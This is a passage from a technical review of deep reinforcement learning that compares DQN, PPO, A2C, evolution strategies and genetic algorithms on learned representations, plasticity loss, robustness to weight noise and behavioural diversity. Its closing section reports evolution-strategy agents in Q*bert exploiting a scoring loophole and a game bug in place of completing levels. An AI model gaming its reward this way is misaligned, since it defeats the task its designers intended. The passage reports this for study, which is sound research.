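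DQN's attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, so a DQN agent with a small buffer looked much like A2C or PPO. DQN agents with small buffers also lost less performance when the bricks changed colour, and the researchers report that this held at comparable scores. Buffer size had a weaker effect on QR-DQN, and they concluded that something else must contribute to its sensitivity.

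This is probably the study's best evidence that the profile measures something real. The main experiment compared only four algorithms, which fell into two groups that differ in many ways. Here the learning rule stayed the same, and in DQN the attention to the bricks and the damage from recolouring them decreased together.

It is less clear why the buffer matters. Beylier and colleagues suggest that a buffer lets the algorithm reuse rare but informative events many times, which would tie the network to the brick patterns present at those moments. But under their settings a larger buffer doesn't increase the reuse. DQN trained on a batch of 32 steps after every fourth step of play. In a full buffer of size $M$, a step stays for $M$ further steps and so for $M/4$ updates, and in each update it appears $32/M$ times on average:

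$$\frac{M}{4} \times \frac{32}{M} = 8$$

The network therefore uses each step about eight times, whatever the size of the buffer. A larger buffer spreads those uses over a longer time and mixes data from many games. A buffer of 100 steps holds a fragment of one game, in which the wall hardly changes, so the bricks can't help the network tell a good position from a bad one. With 100,000 steps, the buffer includes every stage of the wall's destruction.

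Varied data can't be the whole explanation either. A2C and PPO collected their data from 100 copies of the game running in parallel, so they also saw many different walls at once, yet they gave the bricks little attention. The most likely explanation is that a network comes to depend on the bricks when its data are varied and it also has to predict the score accurately. The weaker result for QR-DQN fits this, as does the SARSA agent in the maze, which grouped positions by task without any buffer.

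Lapuschkin and colleagues had also tested buffer sizes of 50,000, 1 million and 5 million in Breakout. Relevance moved to the tunnel area with all three. When this shift started later, they attributed the delay to the many early game states still in the memory. They also argued that a small memory holds too few late-game positions for the agent to learn tunnel-building well. Their smallest buffer was 500 times as large as the smallest in Beylier and colleagues' newer study, so they would not have seen the drop in attention found there.

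### What counts as an algorithm

Beylier and colleagues define an algorithm as a learning rule together with its hyperparameters, which they describe as standard practice in benchmarking. Under this definition, the comparison is between four packages of settings:

| Setting | A2C | PPO | DQN | QR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.00025 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
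| Source of data | 100 parallel games | 100 parallel games | Buffer of 100,000 steps | Buffer of 100,000 steps |
| Weight on the critic's error | 0.25 | 0.5 | No critic | No critic |
| Steps between updates of the target network | No target network | No target network | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Some of these could affect the profiles on their own. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value with A2C's discount factor of 0.99, but only 13% with PPO's 0.98, so bricks that the ball would reach much later contributed less to the values that PPO's critic learned to predict. This could be one reason the profiles differed within families.

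The definition suits someone who wants to know what to expect from a standard package, but it doesn't help determine whether learning values or learning a policy makes the difference. In the buffer experiment, changing a single row of the table moved DQN's attention to the bricks most of the way to A2C's level, even though the learning rule stayed the same. Raising the weight on the critic's error, the test that would help explain PPO's maze network, would help here too. If a network relies on the bricks because it has to predict the score, the bricks' share of attention in A2C and PPO should rise, and recolouring them should do more damage.

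## Actor and critic networks within one agent

The comparisons of DQN with PPO changed the learning objective, the source of the data and often the settings at the same time. An actor-critic agent allows a cleaner comparison because its actor and critic learn the same task from the same rollouts. If the learning objective shapes representations, the actor's and critic's representations should differ.

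The critic is an imperfect stand-in for a value-based agent because it estimates the value of states rather than actions and doesn't choose the moves. But the critic and actor don't differ in whether they use a replay buffer or in how they explore.

### Shared and separate encoders

An *encoder* is the part of a network that turns an input into a *code*, the hidden activity from which the output layers compute their results. In many PPO agents the actor and critic share one encoder. In others each has its own. Sharing saves computation and lets the actor and critic use each other's features, but a shared encoder must then reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

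$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\, L_{\text{value}}$$

Here $L_{\text{policy}}$ is PPO's objective with the sign reversed, $L_{\text{value}}$ is the critic's squared error, and $c$ is often 0.5.

Reducing the two losses can require opposite changes to the same weight. Suppose raising one weight slightly lowers the policy loss at a rate of 0.2 and raises the value loss at a rate of 1. With $c = 0.5$, the total loss rises at a rate of 0.3, so training lowers the weight and makes the policy worse. With $c = 0.1$, the total loss falls at a rate of 0.1, so training raises the weight and makes the critic worse.

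According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the critic's loss dominates, the features may predict returns well but do little to improve the policy, and if the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training. In the maze task used by Halvagal and colleagues, the actor's signal dominated PPO's shared encoder.

One compromise is to let the critic use the shared encoder's output without updating the encoder. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a robot navigation system that uses sound and depth and blocks the critic's gradient before it reaches the encoder. According to the paper, this gradient can interfere with the policy, particularly while the critic is still adjusting to the size of the returns. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports the same conflict in TD3, an actor-critic method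 that, unlike PPO, learns from a replay buffer. Training was stable with separate encoders, and with a shared encoder that the critic's loss did not update. When both losses updated the shared encoder, the gradients kept growing and performance collapsed.

### Why the best codes differ

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the conflict goes deeper than interfering gradients, because an actor and a critic need different information. Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It accepts or rejects each part, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. If every correct decision earns 1 point and the agent makes no mistakes, four of its states look like this:

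| Parts left, including this one | This part | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Good | Accept | 3 |
| 3 | Defective | Reject | 3 |
| 1 | Good | Accept | 1 |
| 1 | Defective | Reject | 1 |

The actor needs only two codes, one for good parts and one for defective parts. The critic also needs only two, but they must divide the states by how many parts are left. An actor given only the critic's code couldn't distinguish good parts from defective ones, so its best policy would be to reject every part to keep the episode from ending early.

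The same contrast appeared in the maze, where PPO grouped positions by best action and DQN's groups matched the positions' values. The actor and critic can still share an encoder if it has enough capacity to keep all four states in the example apart, but that encoder must preserve distinctions that one of its two outputs never uses.

### What trained actors and critics encode

Garcin and colleagues tested this with three policy-gradient algorithms: PPO, phasic policy gradient (PPG) and DCPG. PPG alternates PPO updates with a second phase that trains the actor's encoder to predict values, using data from 32 rounds of play. DCPG is a close variant with delayed value targets. For each of the 16 games in Procgen, which generates levels at random, the researchers trained agents with shared or separate encoders on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They also trained agents to control bodies in the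 physics simulator Brax from images overlaid with distracting videos.

They measured the content of each code by its *mutual information* with some other quantity:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

where $H$ is entropy. It gives the reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from knowing $X$. A code that always identified one of 200 equally likely levels would carry 7.6 bits about the level, and one that only narrowed it down to half of them would carry 1 bit. Garcin and colleagues estimated these quantities from 4,096 time steps of play by each trained agent. For PPO on Procgen, separating the encoders changed the information in the codes as follows, compared with a shared encoder:

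| Information in the code | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive codes | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two codes come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The largest difference, in the last row, is that the critic's code carried roughly 100 times as much information as the actor's about which states follow one another. This makes sense because a state's value depends on the values of the states after it, while in the assembly-line example the best action for one part gives no information about the next.

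The policy's output layer chooses the action from the actor's code alone, so the code must keep most of the information about that choice. This makes the actor's gain in action information less surprising. The critic's loss of action information is better evidence because the design doesn't require it.

In PPO, the actor and critic encoders carried almost the same amount of value information, although Garcin and colleagues describe the critic as specialising in value. The actor kept about 90% of the value information available in the observations and the critic kept 94%, a difference within the margin of error. The actor kept 52% of the available information about the level's identity, compared with 88% for the critic. PPO's critic therefore differs from its actor mainly in what it encodes about levels and transitions.

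The training settings explain some of the contrast. On Procgen, the shared encoder trained three times on each batch of data, while the separate actor trained once and the separate critic nine times. Nine passes over the same data could make a critic memorise individual levels regardless of its objective. But in Brax, the separate actor and critic each made one pass, and Garcin and colleagues report that the representations specialised there too.

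Network size is a less likely explanation. Two encoders have twice the parameters of one, but PPO with separate encoders outscored a shared network with four times as many parameters. Garcin and colleagues also changed the actor's code directly by adding a loss called MICo, which arranges codes according to differences in value. In PPO, this made the actor's code more like a critic's, raising the share of level information in it from 52% to 85%. Adding the loss generally lowered performance across the algorithms.

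PPG is a partial exception, because it deliberately trains the actor to predict values and performs well. Its actor kept more level information with a separate encoder (75.5%) than with a shared one (70%). Learning values helped the actor only when the values came from large, varied batches. Garcin and colleagues concluded that values help an actor when they reflect something common to many levels, which also matters for play on unseen levels.

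### How the critic affects exploration

The separate actor's representation gained 37% more information about values, which is odd if nothing teaches it to predict them. The actor and critic had separate weights and optimisers, so the critic could influence the actor only through the advantages.

Garcin and colleagues considered whether the advantages train the actor to extract more value information from each image or lead it to states whose images contain more of it. To find out, they divided the value information in the code by the value information in the observations. The actor kept 89.3% of the available value information with a shared encoder and 90.1% with a separate one, so the observations contained more of it and the actor had not become better at extracting it.

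That could be a side effect of skill, since the agents with separate encoders also scored higher and would have reached different parts of the games. But skill alone can't explain why, when the researchers added the MICo loss to the critic, the observations mostly contained more value information even though PPO's performance fell. The critic seems to steer the agent towards experience that suits the critic's objective, which changes the agent's style of play without directly changing the actor's weights.

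In theory, subtracting a critic's estimate for the current state doesn't change the policy gradient on average, because the estimate is the same for every action. But PPO's advantages also include the critic's estimates for later states, which depend on the action. If the critic overrates some part of a game, actions that lead there look better than they are.

Errors in the critic's value estimate for the current state can also do harm when samples are few. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) studies a critic that can't distinguish between several environments. Suppose the usual return is 1.0 in an easy environment and 0.2 in a hard one, so the critic predicts 0.6 for both. A poor action that earns 0.8 in the easy environment then gets an advantage of +0.2 instead of −0.2, and a good action that earns 0.4 in the hard one gets −0.2 instead of +0.2. These errors would cancel over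 enough samples, but successful episodes in hard environments are often rare. The study found that giving the critic the environment's identity corrected the signs of the advantages. This may be one reason a critic benefits from encoding the level's identity, even though the actor doesn't.

### Effective rank and dormant neurons

The families may also differ in how much capacity their networks retain during training. Researchers call a network's ability to keep learning *plasticity*. Two common measures track how much hidden activity has become redundant or disappeared.

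*Effective rank* measures redundancy. Researchers record the last hidden layer's activity for many states in a table $\Phi$, with a row for each state and a column for each unit. The table's *singular values* $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strong its activity is along each independent direction. If all the units rise and fall together, only the first singular value is above zero, and the layer can distinguish states along only one dimension. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the effective rank as the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

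$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i} \ge 0.99\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of units. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, squared the singular values first, which gives the weaker directions less influence. In a layer of four units, the choice can matter a great deal:

| Singular values | Rank from plain values | Rank from squared values |
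|---|---|---|
| 30, 27, 23, 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 90, 8, 1.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

A *dormant neuron* is a unit with little or no activity for any input. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave each unit a score, its average activity divided by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb E_x\, |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H} \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb E_x\, |h_k(x)|}$$

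where $h_i(x)$ is the activity of unit $i$ for input $x$ and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. If four units have average activities of 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0, their scores are 2, 1.95, 0.05 and 0. One of them is dormant at $\tau = 0$ and two are at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Capacity loss in value-based agents

Kumar and colleagues found that the effective rank of DQN's features stayed high at first and then fell steeply. In networks trained on fixed datasets of Atari play, only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions were still active at the end of training. Performance usually fell along with the rank. In agents that collected their own data, the rank collapsed sooner when the agents made more updates per step of play.

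They traced the problem to *bootstrapping*, which means training a network on targets that include its own earlier estimates. When they trained it on complete observed returns, the rank didn't collapse. Their mathematical model suggests why. It treats learning as repeated rounds of fitting, and a pattern with strength $s$ in one round has built up after $k$ rounds to

$$1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{k-1}$$

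A pattern with $s = 0.98$ and one with $s = 0.5$ start out equal, but the first approaches 50 and the second only 2. As the strong patterns grow larger relative to the weak ones, the effective rank falls. The model assumes a fixed policy and a simplified network, so the experiment with observed returns is the stronger evidence.

This seems to contradict the finding of Lyle and colleagues that training made DQN treat states more separately. But their measure depends on all of a network's weights, while effective rank describes only the activity of the last hidden layer. Kumar and colleagues also saw the worst collapses in effective rank with fixed datasets or with more updates than DQN normally makes.

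Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN trained on Atari, and that these neurons mostly stayed dormant. Removing them didn't affect the agent's performance, but the harm appeared when the network had to learn something new. The researchers trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a strong DQN agent, and its performance got worse over time, while a freshly initialised network kept improving.

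Moving targets seem to be the main cause of dormant neurons. In an image classifier, the number of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time Sokar and colleagues shuffled them. In DQN, dormant neurons still accumulated on a fixed dataset, but their number fell when the targets were fixed as well. The researchers' ReDo method, which periodically resets dormant neurons, reduced their number and improved performance.

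### Capacity loss in PPO

These experiments did not show whether the problem occurs only in networks that learn values. Moalla and colleagues trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, each with two types of hidden unit. In most runs they gave the actor and the critic separate networks, so the actor did not have to predict values. The actor's rank still fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot set-ups, and performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. Collapse therefore does not require the actor's own network to bootstrap. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen earlier, as more updates did in DQN.

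The collapse generally didn't begin in the critic. In Phoenix, a shooting game, for example, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed. After a total collapse, every unit in the actor's last hidden layer was dead, so the network gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Someone tracking only the policy's entropy might mistake this for healthy exploration.

PPO's clipping should prevent such a drastic change, but it works one state at a time. Moalla and colleagues showed how it fails in a network with only one live feature. In a numerical version of their example, this feature is 1 in state $x$ and 0.5 in state $y$, and the first of two actions is good in both. The network computes its probability as

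$$\pi(a_1 \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\phi(s)}}$$

where $\phi(s)$ is the feature and $w$ is a weight that starts at 0. Both probabilities start at 0.5, which puts the usual clipping limit at 0.6. State $x$ reaches this limit when $w = 0.41$. State $y$ reaches it only when $w = 0.81$, so its updates keep raising the shared weight. By then, the probability in $x$ is 0.69. Clipping has stopped $x$'s own updates, but it can't stop $y$'s updates from changing the policy in $x$, and it doesn't pull the probability back.

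In a healthy network, different states use different features, so an update for one state has less effect on the others. In trained Atari agents, the probability ratios went furthest past the clipping limits around the time of collapse. They showed no clear relation to the features while the features were still rich. To test the connection, Moalla and colleagues penalized changes in the hidden layer's inputs during each round of updates. This kept more neurons active, reduced violations of the clipping limits and prevented collapse in two games, Phoenix and NameThisGame.

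Work on *churn*, in which an update for some inputs changes the outputs for others, supports the same mechanism. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which churn in the policy network and churn in the value network make each other worse.

Sharing an encoder can prevent the collapse or cause it. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, sharing lowered the highest ranks but made very low ones rarer, and it reduced violations of the clipping limits. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank and the agent's performance collapsed with sharing. When Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. This is good evidence that the frequency of rewards affects whether sharing helps, at least in Atari games. It also limits what we can conclude from Garcin and colleagues'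 preference for separate encoders, which is based on different games.

### A problem common to both families

Later work confirms that both value-based and policy-gradient agents lose capacity. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this loss across several environments and several ways of changing the data. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained PPO to choose video quality as connection speed kept changing, and dormant neurons accumulated in both the policy and the value network. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) found that one repair method reduced the loss of capacity in two value-based multi-agent algorithms, QMIX and QPLEX, and in MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO.

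The routes to collapse seem to differ. Bootstrapping contributes in value-based agents, whereas the failure of clipping is specific to PPO and similar methods. It's harder to say which family is affected more. Kumar and colleagues and Moalla and colleagues calculated rank differently, so their numbers aren't comparable, and the two main measures, effective rank and the share of dormant neurons, can give conflicting results. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, 40–45% of MAPPO's neurons became dormant, against 10–18% with a method that resets them. Yet MAPPO had the higher effective rank, at 9–10 against about 7, which the study attributed to noise from dormant neurons. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) notes that many measures correlate with the loss of plasticity,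 but its causes remain unclear.

Evolved networks may be an exception. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, ES and a GA on sequences of 20 tasks. The share of dormant neurons kept rising in PPO's networks as the tasks changed. In the ES and GA networks, it depended on the task but didn't build up. The researchers suggested that changing tasks cause dormancy only when a network learns by gradient descent. A neuron that is silent for every input receives no gradient, so gradient descent can't revive it directly, but a random mutation can still change its weights.

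The comparison included no value-based agent. The researchers counted dormant neurons in a network with the population's average weights. The GA never selects this network or uses it to play, so the count may not describe the agents that do play.

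## Evolved networks: tolerance to changed weights and range of behaviour

Random mutations can reactivate an inactive neuron, but they can also make a good network play much worse. Because evolved networks are mutated throughout training, they might tolerate more damage to their weights than other networks. They might also show a wider range of behaviour, since evolution produces many different networks.

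### Why ES maximises the average over a cloud of networks

Let $R(w)$ be the expected return of a network with weights $w$. ES draws copies $\theta = w + \sigma\varepsilon$, which form a cloud of width $\sigma$ around $w$. The average return over this cloud is

$$J(w) = \mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\left[R(w + \sigma\varepsilon)\right]$$

Moving $w$ doesn't change the return of any particular copy $\theta$, only the probability $p_w(\theta)$ that ES draws it. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, use this to derive the gradient:

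$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb E_\theta\left[R(\theta)\, \nabla_w \log p_w(\theta)\right] = \mathbb E_\theta\left[R(\theta)\, \frac{\theta - w}{\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb E_\varepsilon\left[R(w + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\right]$$

Replacing the last expectation with an average over $n$ copies gives exactly the ES update. The update therefore climbs $J$, the average over the cloud, and not $R$, the return of the network at its centre. For small $\sigma$ the two are related by

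$$J(w) \approx R(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 R}{\partial w_i^2}$$

At a peak of $R$ the second derivatives are negative, so $J$ subtracts a penalty that grows with the sharpness of the peak.

Take a network with a single weight and two good settings. A tall, narrow peak of height 10 and width 0.1 lies at $w = 0$, and a lower, broad one of height 6 and width 1 lies at $w = 5$. Both are bell curves, and averaging a bell curve of height $H$ and width $b$ over the cloud lowers its top to $Hb/\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2}$:

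| Noise width $\sigma$ | Average at the tall peak | Average at the broad peak | Better for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Tall |
| 0.02 | 9.81 | 6.00 | Tall |
| 0.1 | 7.07 | 5.97 | Tall |
| 0.2 | 4.47 | 5.88 | Broad |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 5.37 | Broad |

The best setting for ES changes at $\sigma \approx 0.135$. For a method that maximises the return of one network, the tall peak is always better, although any hill-climbing method may end on the peak nearer its start. Policy-gradient methods also average over noise, but only in their actions.

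The GA behaves differently from ES even with the same noise. If a parent is at the top of the tall peak and $\sigma = 0.2$, its children average only 4.47 points, but about 39% of them still score above 6. A GA that keeps the top few per cent will choose all its parents from this group, however badly the other children score, so it stays on the tall peak.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) is compatible with this account, though it appears to dispute it. It proves that, with enough copies, ES gives the same gradient as the finite-difference method, which estimates a slope by changing the weights and measuring the change in return. But the proof uses changes as large as those in ES, so both calculations estimate the slope of $J$. A finite-difference method estimates the slope of $R$ only when its steps are tiny. A more serious qualification is that the ES of Salimans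 and colleagues replaces returns with ranks. It still rewards weights whose copies do well, but once a copy ranks last, doing even worse makes no difference.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed the effect on artificial landscapes with two weights. One was a hill with a small hole of zero reward at its summit. With $\sigma = 0.16$, ES centred its cloud on the hole because most copies landed on the high ground around it. The central network, which researchers normally keep, therefore scored zero. Another landscape was a ridge that narrowed as it rose. ES with $\sigma = 0.12$ stopped partway, while ordinary gradient ascent reached the end. On a third landscape, wide noise helped ES cross a stretch with no reward, because some copies had landed on the far side.

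### The walking test

Lehman and colleagues then tested full-sized networks on a standard task, making a simulated humanoid walk quickly without wasting energy. They trained ten networks with ES, ten with a GA and ten with TRPO. All had the same design, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. The researchers compared the networks at matched scores, taking each at a point where it averaged about 6,000 points, the usual threshold for competent walking.

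For each network, they measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes, then made 1,000 copies with random noise added to the weights and ran each copy for 100 episodes. The robustness score was the median copy's reward divided by the original's.

With noise of 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their reward than the GA or TRPO networks ($p < 0.01$). The GA had trained with much smaller mutations, of 0.00224, because larger ones destroyed too many of its networks. Lehman and colleagues found that even with this smaller noise, the GA networks lost more of their reward than the ES networks did with noise of 0.02. The TRPO networks were also more robust than the GA networks at either noise level, although TRPO never adds noise to the weights.

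The comparison between ES and TRPO confirms the derivation but is weak evidence about robustness in general, because the test used the same noise, 0.02, that ES had trained with. More surprisingly, the GA's networks did badly under their own training noise, so the claim that evolved networks tolerate mutations holds here for ES but not for the GA. The GA's selection method probably explains this. It kept the best 5% of about 12,500 networks, so a parent's lineage could continue even if nearly all its children failed.

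The test also has the same scale problem as the Atari zoo's test. If ES produced larger weights than TRPO, the ES networks would look more robust for that reason alone.

### Why Atari gave a different answer

In the Atari zoo, A2C and IMPALA tolerated weight noise best and ES had no clear advantage. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Walking | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before adding noise | All about 6,000 | Very different between algorithms |
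| Weights disturbed | All | Convolutional layers only |
| Noise during ES training | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Noise during GA training | 0.00224 | 0.002 |
| Policy-gradient methods | TRPO | A2C and IMPALA |

The unmatched scores alone are enough reason to trust the walking result more. The Atari test also changed only the convolutional layers, which in the standard Atari network hold about 78,000 of 1.7 million weights, less than 5%, so it left out most of the noise that ES had trained with. But this should have made the test easier for ES, so it can't by itself explain why A2C did better.

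Virtual batch normalisation may be a better explanation. This component of the ES agents rescales the activity in each layer using a fixed set of game screens. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that Salimans and colleagues used it to make the network's output more sensitive to noise in the weights. ES needs this sensitivity on Atari because it learns nothing if all its copies choose the same actions. Such and colleagues list the same component, with 128 screens, in their settings for the zoo's ES. The Atari test may therefore have penalised ES for a feature that made its training work.

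The policy-gradient agents may also have benefited from their entropy bonus, which was 0.01 for both A2C and IMPALA. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that such a bonus smooths the landscape and leads to flatter solutions. Training A2C without the bonus and repeating the noise test would show whether the bonus made a difference.

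The GA's agents, however, tolerated weight noise less well than policy-gradient agents in both the walking and Atari experiments.

### A later test with scaled noise

Nisioti and colleagues (2026) compared ES, a GA and several versions of PPO on changing tasks. To account for differences in scale, they added noise to each layer in proportion to the size of its weights, then found the noise level at which half of the disturbed networks no longer solved the task. At a level of 0.1, the change is one tenth as large as the layer's weights taken together.

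ES tolerated more noise than PPO in every setting, so its advantage on the walking task probably wasn't due only to larger weights. The researchers also checked whether random noise was an unfair test of PPO, which updates its weights along gradients. PPO tolerated changes along its own path of updates no better than random ones.

This time the GA came second to ES, ahead of PPO. In the walking test the policy-gradient method came ahead of the GA, but there Lehman and colleagues disturbed one of the GA's best individuals, whereas Nisioti and colleagues disturbed a network with the population's average weights. Averaging many individuals scattered over a fitness peak gives a point near its middle, where the weights can change more in any direction before performance drops.

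Differences in skill may explain part of the gap between ES and PPO. Returns were scaled so that an untrained network scored 0 and the best method scored 1, and a network counted as solving the task if it scored at least 0.5. An agent that starts at 0.6 fails after a small loss, while one that starts at 1 can lose almost half its return and still pass. PPO had become worse at learning new tasks in most environments, so it often started closer to the threshold. Nisioti and colleagues report that their measures are robust to other thresholds, but comparing networks with equal returns would be more convincing.

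They also found that when a task changed, agents were better at both learning the new task and remembering the old one if many of their copies with changed weights could solve both tasks. ES had the best balance of learning and remembering in eight of 18 settings, and no version of PPO clearly had the best balance in any.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, PPO and its variants scored higher than ES and the GA even when the task never changed. The researchers suggest that good running requires finely tuned weights, which would make HalfCheetah a real case of the thinning ridge. When they reversed the controls in two simple tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, the GA learned both versions but ES failed. Its copies all scored about the same after the switch, so the scores didn't show which way to change the weights.

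Lehman and colleagues wondered whether networks that tolerate changed weights also tolerate changes in their surroundings. The Atari agents of Chrabaszcz and colleagues suggest that they don't necessarily. Their best ES agent for Breakout averaged 106 points over 30 games with a standard deviation of 158, although the games differed only in the number of idle frames at the start, which was at most 30. But the researchers didn't measure how well this agent tolerated weight noise, so it may have been sensitive to both kinds of change.

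### Describing a policy by the states it visits

Comparing the range of behaviour that algorithms produce requires a measure of how differently two agents behave, and comparing only their actions can mislead. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) gives the example of two agents that differ in a single action beside a doorway, so that one explores the next room and the other never enters it. Conversely, two agents may choose completely different actions in places that neither can reach, which has no effect on how they behave.

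Their alternative compares the states each policy visits. They first pool the states from all the policies and describe them with a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, usually 64. Then they shift the centre $\mu_k$ of each cluster towards the states that one policy visited there:

$$\hat\mu_k = \alpha_k m_k + (1 - \alpha_k)\, \mu_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_k + 16}$$

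Here $n_k$ is the number of the policy's states that belong to cluster $k$ and $m_k$ is their average. If a cluster's centre is at 0 and a policy visits it 48 times at an average position of 2, then $\alpha_k = 0.75$ and the centre moves to 1.5. The list of shifted centres summarises the policy. The distance between policies $i$ and $j$ is

$$d(i,j) = \frac12 \sum_k w_k\, (\hat\mu_k^i - \hat\mu_k^j)^\top\, \Sigma_k^{-1}\, (\hat\mu_k^i - \hat\mu_k^j)$$

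where $w_k$ is the share of the pooled states in cluster $k$ and $\Sigma_k$ describes its spread. The method comes from speaker recognition, where it summarises a voice.

The method records where a policy goes within each cluster much better than how often it goes there. In the earlier example of a left room and a right room, one cluster is centred on each room. If a policy always goes left, the left cluster's centre is already in the right place and the right cluster stays unchanged. A policy that always goes right also leaves both clusters where they were, so the distance between the two policies is zero. Kanervisto and colleagues note that the method could also adjust the clusters' weights, which would correct this. The problem should be less severe in their control tasks, where states vary continuously and policies can differ within a cluster.

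### How much behaviour each algorithm covered

Kanervisto and colleagues used this measure to compare A2C and PPO with two evolutionary methods, NEAT and CMA-ES, on five simple control tasks. NEAT evolves a network's structure as well as its weights, and CMA-ES adjusts the shape of the distribution from which it samples mutations as it learns. They compared roughly 30,000 policies and plotted them using t-SNE.

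NEAT and CMA-ES covered wide areas of the maps. A2C's policies formed small clouds, and on the harder tasks each PPO run traced a narrow, worm-like path. The researchers expected this, but they gave no numerical measure of the area covered.

The sampling also favoured evolution. For A2C and PPO, the researchers stored 500 successive versions of one agent from each of five runs. For the evolutionary methods, they used one run and stored a quarter of the population every tenth generation, including mutants that selection would soon discard. The maps therefore support the claim that evolution tries more kinds of behaviour, but not that its finished agents are more varied. Testing that would require comparing the final agents from many runs at matched scores.

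The researchers did publish numbers for A2C and PPO. They added up the distances between 50 successive versions of each agent to measure how far its behaviour moved during training, and averaged the totals over five runs:

| Task | PPO with the usual clipping range (0.2) | PPO with almost no clipping (10) | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 11.3 | 51.5 | 61.8 |
| LunarLander | 9.7 | 21.5 | 29.4 |
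| Pendulum | 1.3 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| CartPole | 13.6 | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Acrobot | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

On the first three tasks, A2C's behaviour changed much more than PPO's, and loosening PPO's clipping removed a large part of the difference. PPO's narrow paths on BipedalWalker are therefore mostly an effect of the clipping setting. A2C's behaviour changed less than PPO's on CartPole and slightly less on Acrobot, so neither algorithm's behaviour consistently changes more.

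Nisioti and colleagues' later experiments also suggest that a population alone doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. They trained eight PPO agents together, repeatedly replacing the weakest with copies of the strongest, and the agents soon became alike. The GA's population stayed diverse, and rewarding novelty made it more diverse. In DeepSea, a task with a single rewarded path, the GA found the path again after 11% of the changes to the controls, and after 57% with a reward for novelty. The researchers measured diversity by comparing actions in the same states, the approach Kanervisto and colleagues warned about, but the success rates don't depend on that measure.

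### Scoring loopholes in Q*bert

A wide search may also find strategies that a game's designers never intended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari games with a simple form of ES. In each round, the algorithm scores 798 mutated copies of the network on one episode each, then moves the network's weights towards a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, where the player completes each level by hopping around a pyramid of platforms, the algorithm found two loopholes.

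The first was to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was close behind. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one. The agent kept repeating this instead of completing the level.

The second was a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game never moved on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The agent failed to trigger the bug in 22 of 30 test games, so its scores varied widely, with an average of 263,242 points and a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two runs of the same algorithm averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and three runs of the ES of Salimans and colleagues averaged between 4,300 and 12,775.

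The selection rule may explain why the trick was so unreliable. Once 50 of the 798 copies (about 6%) trigger the bug in their one episode, they alone determine the update. Copies that are more likely to trigger it still have an advantage, but the failures of the other 94% don't affect the update. In that respect, this form of ES is closer to the GA than to the averaging in the derivation.

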